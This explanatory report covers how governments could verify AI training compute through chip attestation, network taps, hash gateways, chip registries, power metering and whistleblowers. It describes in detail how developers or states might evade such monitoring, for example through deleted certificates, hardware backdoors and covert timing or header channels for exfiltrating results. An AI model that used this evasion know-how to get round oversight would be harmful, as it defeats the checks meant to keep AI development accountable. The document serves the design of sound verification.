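A developer could run a secret job and delete its certificate. To make such deletions detectable, the chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only allows the count to increase. Suppose the count is 1,200 in January and 1,212 in April, but the developer hands over only nine certificates for that period. The verifier then knows that three are missing. The verifier sends a new random number with each request for the count, and the chip includes it in the signed answer, so the developer can't reuse an old answer.

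The developer could also switch off secure boot and run the job with other software. A second counter could record how long the chip runs without approved software. Alternatively, the developer could do the undeclared work on ordinary chips connected to the monitored ones. To prevent this, the monitored chips would have to work only with chips verified to be running the approved software.

With these additions, a ledger could reveal missing entries for the first time, though only for chips that the verifier knows about.

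### Why a rival state may not trust the manufacturer

By mid-2025 Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google had introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a set of security features that includes secure boot and lets parties who distrust each other run an agreed program on secret data. The UK's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on models. The pilot did not measure training compute.

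The manufacturer normally decides which software a chip will accept. If China had to rely on Nvidia's chips to check American developers, Nvidia could in theory approve software that signs false certificates. A verifier might be able to take over software approval, but it would still depend on the manufacturer's hardware.

The security record of such hardware is mixed. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security technologies. Some products have improved, and the publicly known ways of bypassing an iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones with old software. But many faults in a chip's circuits are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

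A state could also hide a backdoor during manufacturing. Researchers have shown that changing the chemical treatment of the silicon can sabotage a chip without adding any parts. Inspectors can remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip, so they could examine only a sample of chips. They might also miss a change to the chemical treatment.

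Baker and colleagues assume the hardest case, in which a government, its chipmakers and its AI companies all cooperate to cheat. A national regulator that trusts the manufacturer has a much easier task, because it only has to stop the developer from tampering with the chips.

### What network traffic reveals

A network tap copies data from a cable, and a separate device can then store, sample or hash the copy. Operators can add taps to existing data centres at several points, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The position determines how much a tap can see:

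| Position | Approximate data rate | Visible | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips inside a server | Terabytes per second | Most of what the chips exchange | Calculations inside each chip |
| Between servers | 100 gigabytes per second | Results that servers combine during training, and programs sent to them | Exchanges inside each server |
| At the edge of the data centre | 12.5 gigabytes per second for a typical link | Files, questions and answers going in and out | All the internal traffic |

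Taps inside a server would reveal the most but are the hardest to build, because the connections are proprietary and manufacturers often package chips and memory together. Traffic between servers at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps there would have to sample the data or store only hashes of it.

The hidden traffic inside a server matters less for very large runs. A server with eight H100 chips at 40% utilisation performs about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year and would take a century to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. To finish sooner, a developer has to use many servers, which must exchange results with each other. But these exchanges can be rare and compressed, as in Covenant-72B, so a tap that samples too little could miss a secret run organised this way.

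A verifier also has to interpret what the tap records. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning a random sample of the small programs sent to the chips, to confirm that they do what the developer says. Showing that the cluster ran only the declared job is an unsolved problem. Confidential Computing makes it harder because it can encrypt the traffic that a tap needs to read. The developer would have to turn the encryption off or share the keys, at least with a secure computer that both sides accept.

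Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a family of proposals for putting such monitoring close to the chips. A device would read the data going in and out of a server or chip and check it against agreed rules. Early versions emphasised enforcement, with a tamper-proof enclosure that would stop the chips from running a forbidden job. This could make even a hidden data centre useless for breaking the rules, but whoever controlled the devices could also disable another country's computers, so the proposals would require several parties to approve any enforcement. Later work has concentrated on verification. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024.

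### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

A cluster's external links carry much less data than its internal network, so a tap on them could hash everything that passes through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway designed for this purpose. A developer could still run an undeclared job, but would find it hard to get the results out unnoticed.

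The gateway hashes the contents of all traffic. A developer could also hide information outside the contents, in the timing of internet messages or in header fields that the sender can fill with almost any number. The gateway therefore evens out the timing and overwrites these fields with random numbers.

If either side alone chose the random numbers, it could hide its own messages in them. The developer and the verifier therefore each choose a number, publish a commitment to it, and reveal it only after both commitments are public. The gateway combines the two numbers, so neither side can control the result.

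The developer also needs to know that the verifier's device sends out only hashes. A passive optical splitter, made by fusing strands of glass fibre, gives both sides the same signal, so the developer can recompute the hashes and compare them with the device's output. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both have to trust the splitter, but inspectors can examine its glass under a microscope.

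Some hidden channels would remain, such as radio signals or small changes in power use. Cankaya considers limiting them to less than a few kilobits a second much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1's weights would take about 205 years, but a page of text would take less than a minute. The gateway would therefore protect well against moving a secretly trained model elsewhere, but poorly against using it inside the data centre to answer a few important questions.

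### An audit in the 2026 system overview

In June 2026, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combined such taps with a method for checking samples of what they record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published it as a working draft. The system is meant for rival states and would work as follows:

1. A tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting it.
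2. A splitter sends the hashes to the developer and the verifier, and each notes when they arrive. The tap sends no times, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
3. The developer keeps the plain data and a list saying what each group of hashes covers, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
5. The developer loads the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre. The room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
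6. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and checks whether the job followed the rules.
7. If all three agree, the result leaves the room. The plain data never do.

If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit. If the repeated computation gives a different result, or the three clusters disagree, the two sides investigate.

The clusters need fast AI chips to repeat the work, and these chips might contain backdoors. In Cankaya's overview, a separate, much simpler computer therefore compares their result with the one the developer claimed. The fast chips receive the inputs but not the claimed result, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

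The system suits inference better than training. During inference, questions and answers pass in and out of a group of a few hundred chips, and a tap at the edge of the group can easily record them. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange far more data, so the monitored area would have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample the internal traffic. If a run spans several data centres, Cankaya proposes sampling the fibre links between them at random, so that the developer can't predict which link the verifier will check.

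Cankaya also argues that verifying a FLOP total would not be enough to stop secret AI development, and so tries to identify every pass of data through a model. A regulator that only wants to know whether a run passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could manage with less detailed evidence.

### Where a ledger fits

The verifier and the developer both receive the hashes directly, so they don't need a blockchain to share them. But a developer might block some hashes on their way to the verifier. Cankaya suggests the taps could sign the top hashes of a growing Merkle tree. The verifier would notice missing hashes when the next top hash didn't match its own list.

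Putting these top hashes on a public ledger would let other countries in an agreement confirm that the developer and the verifier had not worked together to replace the record. The ledger would be a tiny part of the system. One signed top hash per second takes about 96 bytes, while a busy 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 gigabytes in the same second, about 130 million times as much. Most of the cost and difficulty would lie in guarding the building, inspecting the cables, storing the data and repeating the computations.

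### The cost of repeating training exactly

An audit that repeats a computation works best if an honest repetition gives exactly the same result. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong version of the overview, argued that this is too demanding because every library, compiler and part of the data pipeline would have to be repeatable at once, and any update could break that repeatability. Honest developers would face the same burden as cheats, and both would have a reason to move their work to unmonitored computers.

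Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. Tests for an earlier paper had traced the exceptions to operations in which parts of a chip update the same number in no fixed order. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training. Each training step depends on the one before, so the critic said a verifier can't check a sample without a lot of computation.

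That last point is too strong. A verifier can start from saved weights, as in proof-of-learning. Making training repeatable also slowed it only slightly in the zero-knowledge proposal's tests, though these used just eight chips. Neither point resolves the critic's worry about keeping a whole company's software repeatable for years.

Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until the methods for training are ready. This leaves a serious gap for compute declarations, since auditors cannot tell from a finished model how many FLOP its training used.

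*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a design that doesn't require an exact match. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token that left the data centre. If the computation gives the observed token a probability of 50%, that token can hide about one bit of secret information. If the probability is near 100%, the token can hide almost none.

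### False alarms

A check can fail because the developer cheated, a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory, or the verifier's software had an error, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Treating every fault as cheating would soon make the agreement collapse, but excusing every fault would let a developer cheat and blame the equipment.

The overview relies on the idea that a cheating state has to hide its cheating every time, whereas the verifier only has to catch it once. Two commenters objected that this holds only if an alarm reliably means cheating. Suppose the verifier checks 10,000 samples a day and 0.1% of honest samples cause an alarm. It will see about ten false alarms a day, and the daily count will often differ from ten by three or more. A developer whose cheating causes one extra alarm a day could go unnoticed for weeks.

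The objection is strongest where the system has to judge what a model is being used for. Cankaya proposes AI inspectors for this, and they will sometimes be wrong. Checking a compute declaration mostly involves hashes and arithmetic, which should cause fewer false alarms, though silent chip errors would still cause some.

Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and to agree on a procedure for investigating the others. The draft doesn't specify that procedure and asks readers for ideas. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier escalate gradually, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks, and finally calling for a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. This would limit the damage from a false alarm, but the verifier would still have to decide when faults have become too frequent to be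 believed as accidents.

### Tests and existing equipment

Companies already use network taps on a large scale. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and about 100 American service providers have equipment for court-ordered wiretaps. These systems show that taps can record busy networks reliably, but they weren't designed to withstand an operator with the resources of a hostile state.

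Work on taps for AI data centres is at an early stage. According to Cankaya's overview, the engineering company Amodo Design has compared different types of tap and is studying whether passive splitters work on the fastest links. A splitter takes some of the light from the cable, which could cause errors on a link with little signal to spare. If splitters don't work on these links, monitoring training traffic will take longer and cost more.

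Amodo has also run a first test of memory wiping, in which a verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it. If the machine returns them all quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden program or model. Cankaya estimates that for a whole group of servers, wiping the fast memory would take tens of minutes and wiping the built-in drives would take hours.

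The gateway does not exist yet. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but it runs on a programmable commercial switch, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would need simpler, purpose-built hardware.

Forecasts for the whole system vary. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing among what can be verified today or in the near future. That may be true of a cooperative developer, but it is too optimistic for one that wants to cheat, because much of the equipment is missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, expects that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They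 would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had verified. Once a prototype exists, Cankaya wants teams of experts to try to run an undeclared job on the monitored machines and get the results out.

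## Detecting computing that was never declared

Network taps and signed certificates cover only the machines that a verifier knows about, and a ledger contains only what somebody submits. A register of compute declarations could therefore be accurate in every entry and still miss a training run above the legal threshold. It could miss:

- work that the owner of a declared data centre leaves out
- a run split among several companies or sites, each with too small a share to report
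- computing rented in another country
- work at data centres that nobody has declared.

A compute register has no users who would notice a missing entry, as browsers do when they reject unlogged certificates or customers do when they look for their own balances. A verifier therefore has to look for signs of the chips, electricity, money and people that a secret training run would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) divides this search into two tasks. The verifier first checks that known data centres have no large undeclared uses, then that there are no unknown data centres or scattered collections of chips big enough to matter.

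### Adding up chip-hours

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a data centre add up to what its chips could have done. One version works like this:

1. The verifier counts the AI chips and notes their type.
2. It measures how many hours they were active, which gives a total in chip-hours.
3. It checks that the declared jobs took place as described, for example by re-executing samples.
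4. It converts each declared job into chip-hours, by dividing the job's FLOP by the number that one chip performs in an hour.
5. It subtracts these from the total and asks whether the remaining hours would be enough for a run above the threshold.

Suppose a developer keeps 16,384 H100 chips active for 90 days, or 35.4 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour, so the cluster could do 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer declares one run of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which takes 26.7 million chip-hours at that rate. The remaining 8.7 million chip-hours are enough for about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

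The gap doesn't prove a secret run, because the developer may have used the time to answer customers' questions, try out small models or repeat work after a breakdown. But the developer now has a specific number of hours to explain.

### How utilisation changes the gap

The example assumes that the verifier knows the utilisation. Baker and colleagues note that it can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Even a much narrower range makes a large difference:

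| Assumed utilisation | What the cluster could do in 90 days | Left after the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Almost nothing |
| 35% | 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 40% | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 45% | 5.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 50% | 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

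A cautious verifier would assume high utilization, because a developer that uses its chips more efficiently than expected has chip time left over for undeclared computing. But this assumption can put honest developers under suspicion. If a developer achieved only 30% utilization and needed all 90 days for the declared run, a verifier that assumed 50% would suspect it of hiding up to 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

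Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation developers have achieved on similar jobs and machines, instead of a theoretical maximum. The verifier could also help the developer reach that level. Between rival states, this help would mean giving technology to a competitor, though not much, since utilisation of about 50% is already common in training.

Repeated calculations can also create an apparent gap, because the EU's total leaves them out. If the 40% in the example includes them, and the developer redid the whole forward pass, the declared run took about 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and there is no gap. The EU's 30% margin can explain nearly as much of the gap, because a run declared in good faith at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP may have taken 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

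### What power meters add

Power meters can show when the chips were busy. An H100 draws up to 700 watts under a heavy load and much less when idle. If the meters show that the 16,384 chips were busy for 68 days and idle for 22, the cluster's capacity at 40% utilisation falls to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the declared run accounts for all of it. If the chips were busy for all 90 days, the developer has to explain what they were running for the other 22.

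Calculating the number of operations from the electricity used is much harder. In principle, the verifier multiplies the energy used by the number of operations per unit of energy. But the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the precision of the arithmetic, how often the chip fetches data from memory, and the chip's clock speed and temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of its cluster varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

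If a verifier misjudges the energy efficiency by 20%, its total for the example cluster will be off by 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which equals the EU threshold. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an error of just over 3% would put the total off by the same amount. Checking a fixed threshold this way therefore becomes harder as data centres grow.

Where the meters are placed also affects the error. A few standard electricity meters can measure a whole building, but their readings include the cooling and network equipment. Separate meters for thousands of chips would be more precise but might require redesigned servers. Baker and colleagues consider a compromise, one meter per server, good enough for counting active hours. Inspectors would also look for unmetered cables and backup generators, and could compare the meter readings with the amount of cooling.

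Baker and colleagues describe another approach based on the pattern of power draw over time. The verifier runs part of the declared job on a small cluster it trusts, records the pattern and compares it with the data centre's. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify jobs reliably if a state were trying to deceive the verifier. They think temporary access to the code would help.

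### Other uses of the same chips

AI chips can also run weather models and other scientific simulations. In the example, the developer might say it spent ten of the 22 unexplained days on a weather simulation. If the work isn't secret, the verifier can examine the code and results, or rerun parts of the simulation. For confidential work, Baker and colleagues suggest developing special checks, classifying jobs by how they move data, or asking the developer to run such jobs on ordinary processors.

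If the verifier confirms the simulation, 12 days remain unexplained, enough for 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is below the EU threshold, but a second company with a similar gap would bring the total to 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it. Training networks such as Covenant-72B have shown that distant sites can train one model together, so the verifier would also have to add up the unexplained computing at different sites.

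### Counting chips instead of buildings

Compute accounting works only at data centres that the verifier knows about. To find others, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips rather than relying on someone to discover the buildings. The supply chain for advanced AI chips is narrow, while a covert data centre may be hard to spot, and distributed training makes the location of any one building less important. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, from factory records or a count at each site, then track every sale and move.

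An inspector can detect missing chips without checking every one. Suppose an owner has registered 20,000 chips at a site, but 2,000 of them are now elsewhere. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, there is a 96% chance that at least one is missing. The formula is the same as for sampling training steps. The check works only if the owner has no time to bring the missing chips back.

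Finding a large diversion is easier than accounting for every chip. About 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation can reach the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, and about 800 can reach it in a year. If a registry tracked 99.9% of 4 million H100s, the 4,000 it missed would be enough to exceed that threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days would require about 32,500 chips, or 0.8% of the 4 million, so a registry with small gaps could be useful for detecting runs of that size.

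### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip's response time can help show where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer after six milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 900 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. The check reveals only the chip's general area, which owners may prefer to revealing its exact location. It fails if somebody extracts the key, because another machine can then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect chips to need better protection against this.

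The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 to address smuggling to China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original Senate bill, published by the U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Negotiators released the defence bill on 8 December with all three included, but Congress had not held its final votes by the next day, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

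*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, is a version of such a law that might help somewhat with compute declarations. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported data-centre chips. The mechanism could be an electronic location check, an inspection, or a statement by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user, and could require chip designers, sellers and others to supply the information.

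That would amount to a government chip registry, but the amendment exempts chips inside the United States, so the registry would not cover the domestic data centres that American developers use. The amendment also doesn't define "end-user", so it is unclear whether the record for a rented chip would name the cloud company or its customer.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with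 Foster that the technology was readily available, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says working prototypes already run on H100s. These prototypes show that chips can report their location when the owner cooperates, but not that the method would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers could use a flaw in the tracking system to find or even disable chips in sensitive American facilities. Huizenga's version tries to limit this danger by saying the law does not require remote off switches or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's security.

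The inspections may be too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), an analysis by a blogger without legal training, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. Huizenga's amendment uses the same word. Without surprise visits, the 96% chance in the example above would be far too optimistic.

### Computing rented abroad

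A company in one country can use chips in another without moving them. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, but the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act say they do not adequately cover remote access. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

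Voluntary reports depend on a cloud company noticing a problem and wanting to report a paying customer. A regular report of every large customer's chip-hours would be more useful for compute accounting, because the verifier could compare it with the developer's declaration. A location check would not help in this case, since the chips would be where their owner said they were.

### Satellite images, electricity and money

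Baker and colleagues list satellite images, supplier information and financial audits among the supplementary ways to look for undeclared data centres, and consider them less robust than their six main layers. How well they work probably depends on the size of the site. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, plus cooling. That requires a major power connection, which is hard to hide from the electricity company and may be visible from above.

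The 3,250 chips that could reach the EU threshold in 90 days need only about 2.3 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,900 American homes. Many factories use more, so satellite images and electricity bills are better suited to finding sites for the largest runs.

The money may be easier to trace. At $30,000 each, 3,250 chips cost almost $100 million, and an auditor can ask what a company bought for that sum and where it is. The auditor can also look for payments to cloud companies that don't appear in any compute declaration. But auditors can check only the accounts they are given, and a state could pay for a secret project from a budget that outside auditors never see.

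### What employees know

Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. Baker and colleagues also count the construction crews, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and accountants who might know about an undeclared site. Rewards can encourage them to report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Since its rewards are 10–30% of the resulting fines, the reports contributed to fines of at least $2 billion.

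Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 18%. If 200 know, it is 98%. In practice a state could choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little, so the real chance may be much lower.

A potential whistleblower may also be under surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send all relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell from its length who had reported something.

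At such a meeting, an employee who knows of no violation could still notice a false declaration. An engineer might read that her team used 2,000 chips in March but remember that it used 6,000. Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to ask her without revealing the developer's secrets to the verifier. She reads the declaration on a supervised computer whose screen neither side can see. The verifier receives only a hash of the text and compares it with the declaration's hash, which it already has. A ledger would help because the published hash would stop the developer from showing one version to its staff and filing another.

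Intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without the other country's permission, by recruiting informants or intercepting messages. An agency would rarely want to publish what it found, since that could expose its sources, but it could tell inspectors where to look.

### Entries that have to match

Whistleblowers' reports and intelligence would have to stay off a shared ledger to protect their sources. Ordinary business records are more suitable, because at least two parties usually know the same fact. A regulator could require each of them to make an entry:

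| Who makes the entry | What it records | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Serial numbers, buyer and date of sale | The data centre's inventory |
| Data centre owner | Chips received, moved and scrapped | The maker's sales and an inspector's count |
| Cloud company | Chip-hours sold to each large customer | The developer's declaration |
| Electricity supplier | Energy delivered to the site | The active hours that the owner reports |
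| Developer | Each run, with its chip-hours and FLOP | The cloud company's sales or the data centre's records |

Suppose a chip maker records the sale of 20,000 H100s to a cloud company. The cloud company records renting 12,000 of them to a developer for 90 days and 8,000 to other customers. The developer declares a training run on 8,000 of its 12,000 chips. The other 4,000 could have performed 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the regulator asks what they were used for.

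If the developer and the cloud company agree to leave out the 4,000 chips, their two entries will match. But the cloud company's records will then account for only 16,000 of the 20,000 chips the maker sold it. The company might say the other 4,000 were idle, and the regulator could check this against the electricity records. If the chip maker and the electricity supplier also join in, every entry on the ledger will match and be wrong. SLAFKA, the Finnish prototype for nuclear material, has the same weakness when both facilities lie about a shipment.

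Each extra party makes such an agreement harder to keep secret, provided the parties are independent. Google designs its own AI chips, rents them out through its cloud business and uses them to train its Gemini models. Matching entries from these three parts of Google would be much weaker evidence than matching entries from three separate companies. A regulator would then need to get records from the chip factory or the electricity supplier, or carry out its own inspection.

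A government might also control all the companies involved. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip maker could work with a developer from the same country to mislead the verifier about a chip's peak speed, which would distort every calculation based on that figure. They propose comparing the chip with a known one or scanning its circuits, so that the verifier doesn't have to rely on the maker's claim.

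A single regulator could compare these entries in an ordinary database. A shared ledger would be more useful if the chip maker, the data centre and the developer were in different countries, because each government could confirm that they had all compared the same entries.

### Are FLOP totals worth checking?

This work could establish how much computing was done without addressing the regulator's main concern. Many possible rules are about what a model can do or what went into it. One might require a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. To enforce that rule, a verifier has to know which model, data and code the developer used. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified limit on operations would need a separate argument that the limit reduces the danger. Partly for this reason, Cankaya's system is designed to account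 for each pass of data through a model.

Totals may still be worth checking because some of the checks are inexpensive and could begin soon. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they have records of use. Inspectors can also use these checks to clear small operators without looking at their code. A data centre with 2,000 H100s, running without a pause at their full 8-bit speed, would need more than nine months to reach the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and in practice much longer.

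Scher and Thiergart also describe a restriction that would make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Operators would connect the chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text questions and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips normally exchange in training. A single group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than six years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The link would have to be very slow because distributed training networks already compress their updates. However, inspectors could check the link without seeing any code.

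Coarse checks are most useful when the threshold is high and the margin of error is large. They could show that a company with 2,000 chips had not secretly trained one of the world's largest models, but they couldn't reliably tell whether a company that declared 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP had actually used 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Governments that want to enforce a threshold so close to the declared figure will need the more intrusive methods.
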